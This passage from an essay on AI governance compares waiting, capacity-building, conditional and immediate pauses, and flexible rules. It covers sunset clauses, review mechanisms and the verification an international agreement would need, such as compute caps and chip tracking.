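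A long pause might also be hard to end for economic reasons. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on investors' confidence, which a pause would probably destroy. If so, the pause would itself be partly irreversible. Lifland and colleagues propose a rule that lets companies keep serving customers. This would protect the companies' revenue but not the profits that investors expect from future models.

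*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* uses Germany's nuclear moratorium as an example of a temporary measure that lasted. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany shut its oldest reactors for three months. That summer it passed a law to close all its reactors, and the last ones shut in 2023. But Germany had already decided on a phase-out in 2002 and had postponed it only a few months before the accident. This makes the case less alarming, because the moratorium revived an old policy that many voters supported. An AI pause would be most likely to persist if it, too, satisfied people who wanted a ban for other reasons.

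### Rules that expire or change

A law can itself contain options, although Rinehart treats passing one as giving up an option. In the Harvard working paper *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Gibson and Tang (2025) describe AI regulation as an investment that a government can delay, expand, revise or abandon. They favour caution because the possible harm is so great, but they also want governments to monitor the effects of their rules and reopen decisions when new evidence arrives.

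A hypothetical example shows the value of being able to repeal a law. Suppose a law costs 10 a year and would prevent 30 of harm a year if a danger is real, and the probability that it is real is 25 percent. If the law is permanent, it loses 2.5 a year on average. If the government learns after two years whether the danger is real, and repeals the law if it isn't, the average loss is 5 in total over those two years, followed by an average gain of 5 a year. If the government repeals an unnecessary law only half the time, the later gain falls to 1.25 a year.

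Waiting two years and passing the law only if the danger proved real would do even better in this example, because it would avoid the initial loss of 5. Acting early is the better choice only if a two-year delay would add more than 20 in lasting harm when the danger is real, or if the law itself produces the evidence. Gibson and Tang's approach therefore reduces the loss if early regulation turns out to be a mistake, but does not by itself show that regulation should come early.

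A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The American ban on assault weapons, which began in 1994, expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. But legislators often do renew temporary laws. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two until 2020. An expiry date therefore means that a law ends by default, but it doesn't guarantee that the law will end. We can't tell from these two cases how often an AI restriction would outlast its purpose.

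A rule with a review date stays in force while officials examine it, so legislative deadlock cannot cause a necessary restriction to lapse. But an unnecessary rule also stays in force if nobody acts on the review. A government could combine a review with an expiry date by requiring a public report on the evidence several months before a renewal vote.

Recent laws rely more on reviews and updates than on expiration dates. The main state AI safety laws, SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, mostly require companies to publish information, which limits the burden if the rules prove unnecessary. SB 53 also has a state agency recommend changes to its definitions every year, but the legislature must still pass them. According to Winter and Bullock, the EU's AI Act lets officials update many details but not some basic definitions, so they cannot, for instance, switch from regulating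 individual models to regulating companies.

A 2025 proposal in the United States would have forced states to wait by barring them from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, or five in its final version. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Winter and Bullock opposed it because it would have blocked state rules without creating federal ones. A government that wants to keep its options open has reason to avoid such a commitment, even a temporary one.

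### The four policies compared

The table compares the policies on the same four questions and divides restrictions into conditional and immediate pauses. The entries are rough judgments because the details of a law can matter more than its type.

| Policy | Cost now | Persistence after a false alarm | Effect if rivals continue | Time needed after bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Low, apart from legal uncertainty | No restriction to remove | None | Longest |
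| Build capacity | Mainly public money | Reports and agencies probably remain, at low cost | Better information but no restraint | Shorter, after years of preparation |
| Conditional pause | Testing and audits | Depends on the test for resuming | Limited by the leader's head start | Short if the trigger works |
| Immediate pause | Highest | High without an end date | Limited by the leader's head start | None |
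| Flexible rules | Depends on the rule | Lower if the rule expires automatically | Same as for a fixed rule | Short if an agency can make the change |

Bostrom's discussion of pauses suggests a trade-off between the middle two columns. A pause by one company is unlikely to outlast its lead, but it does little to restrain rivals. A strict international ban restrains rivals best, but it is the most likely to last too long because nobody outside it can continue development.

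Waiting periods such as the one Amodei proposes reduce this conflict a little. The law would remain, but the restriction on each model would end after 60 to 90 days unless an agency extended it. A false alarm about one model would do much less harm than if it led to an indefinite halt.

### What an international agreement would need

An American pause longer than the American lead could put another country in front. Westover estimates the lead over China at several months and thinks it is larger than it looks, because Chinese developers rely partly on American progress. Lifland and colleagues add that an American slowdown would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to learn from and fewer new methods to steal. This would slow China, but it would not stop a rival from passing the leader, because once a rival has caught up by copying, it has to advance by its own research.

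An agreement would therefore have to include every country close enough to take the lead, and each would need a way to check on the others. An agreement proposed in 2025 to prevent premature superintelligence would limit the computing power used in training and track AI chips to verify compliance. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Without limits on research, a fixed cap on computing power would weaken every year. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, after two years developers could stay under the cap and train a model that would have needed nine times as much computing power when the cap was set.

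The parties would also have to protect existing models from theft, include military projects, and agree on what evidence would end the restriction and how to respond to cheating. Bostrom describes a more limited version in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres are idle. This version would be easier to end after a false alarm, but it would give researchers less time if the danger were real.

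Governments have taken only small steps in this direction. In September 2026, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could provide evidence sooner, but it doesn't restrict anyone. The White House's Accord on Super Intelligence recommends measures similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. Such evaluators could help with verification if every party accepted them, but a government might see foreign inspectors in its leading laboratories as spies.

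Amodei would begin with companies and democratic governments and seek wider cooperation as far as possible. Lifland would have the United States pause first to show China that it is serious, then negotiate. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead and try to slow China down. A visible pause is more convincing than a promise to stop later because it requires a sacrifice. But it also reduces the American lead, and Chinese negotiators might doubt the intentions of a country that planned to hold China back if the talks failed.
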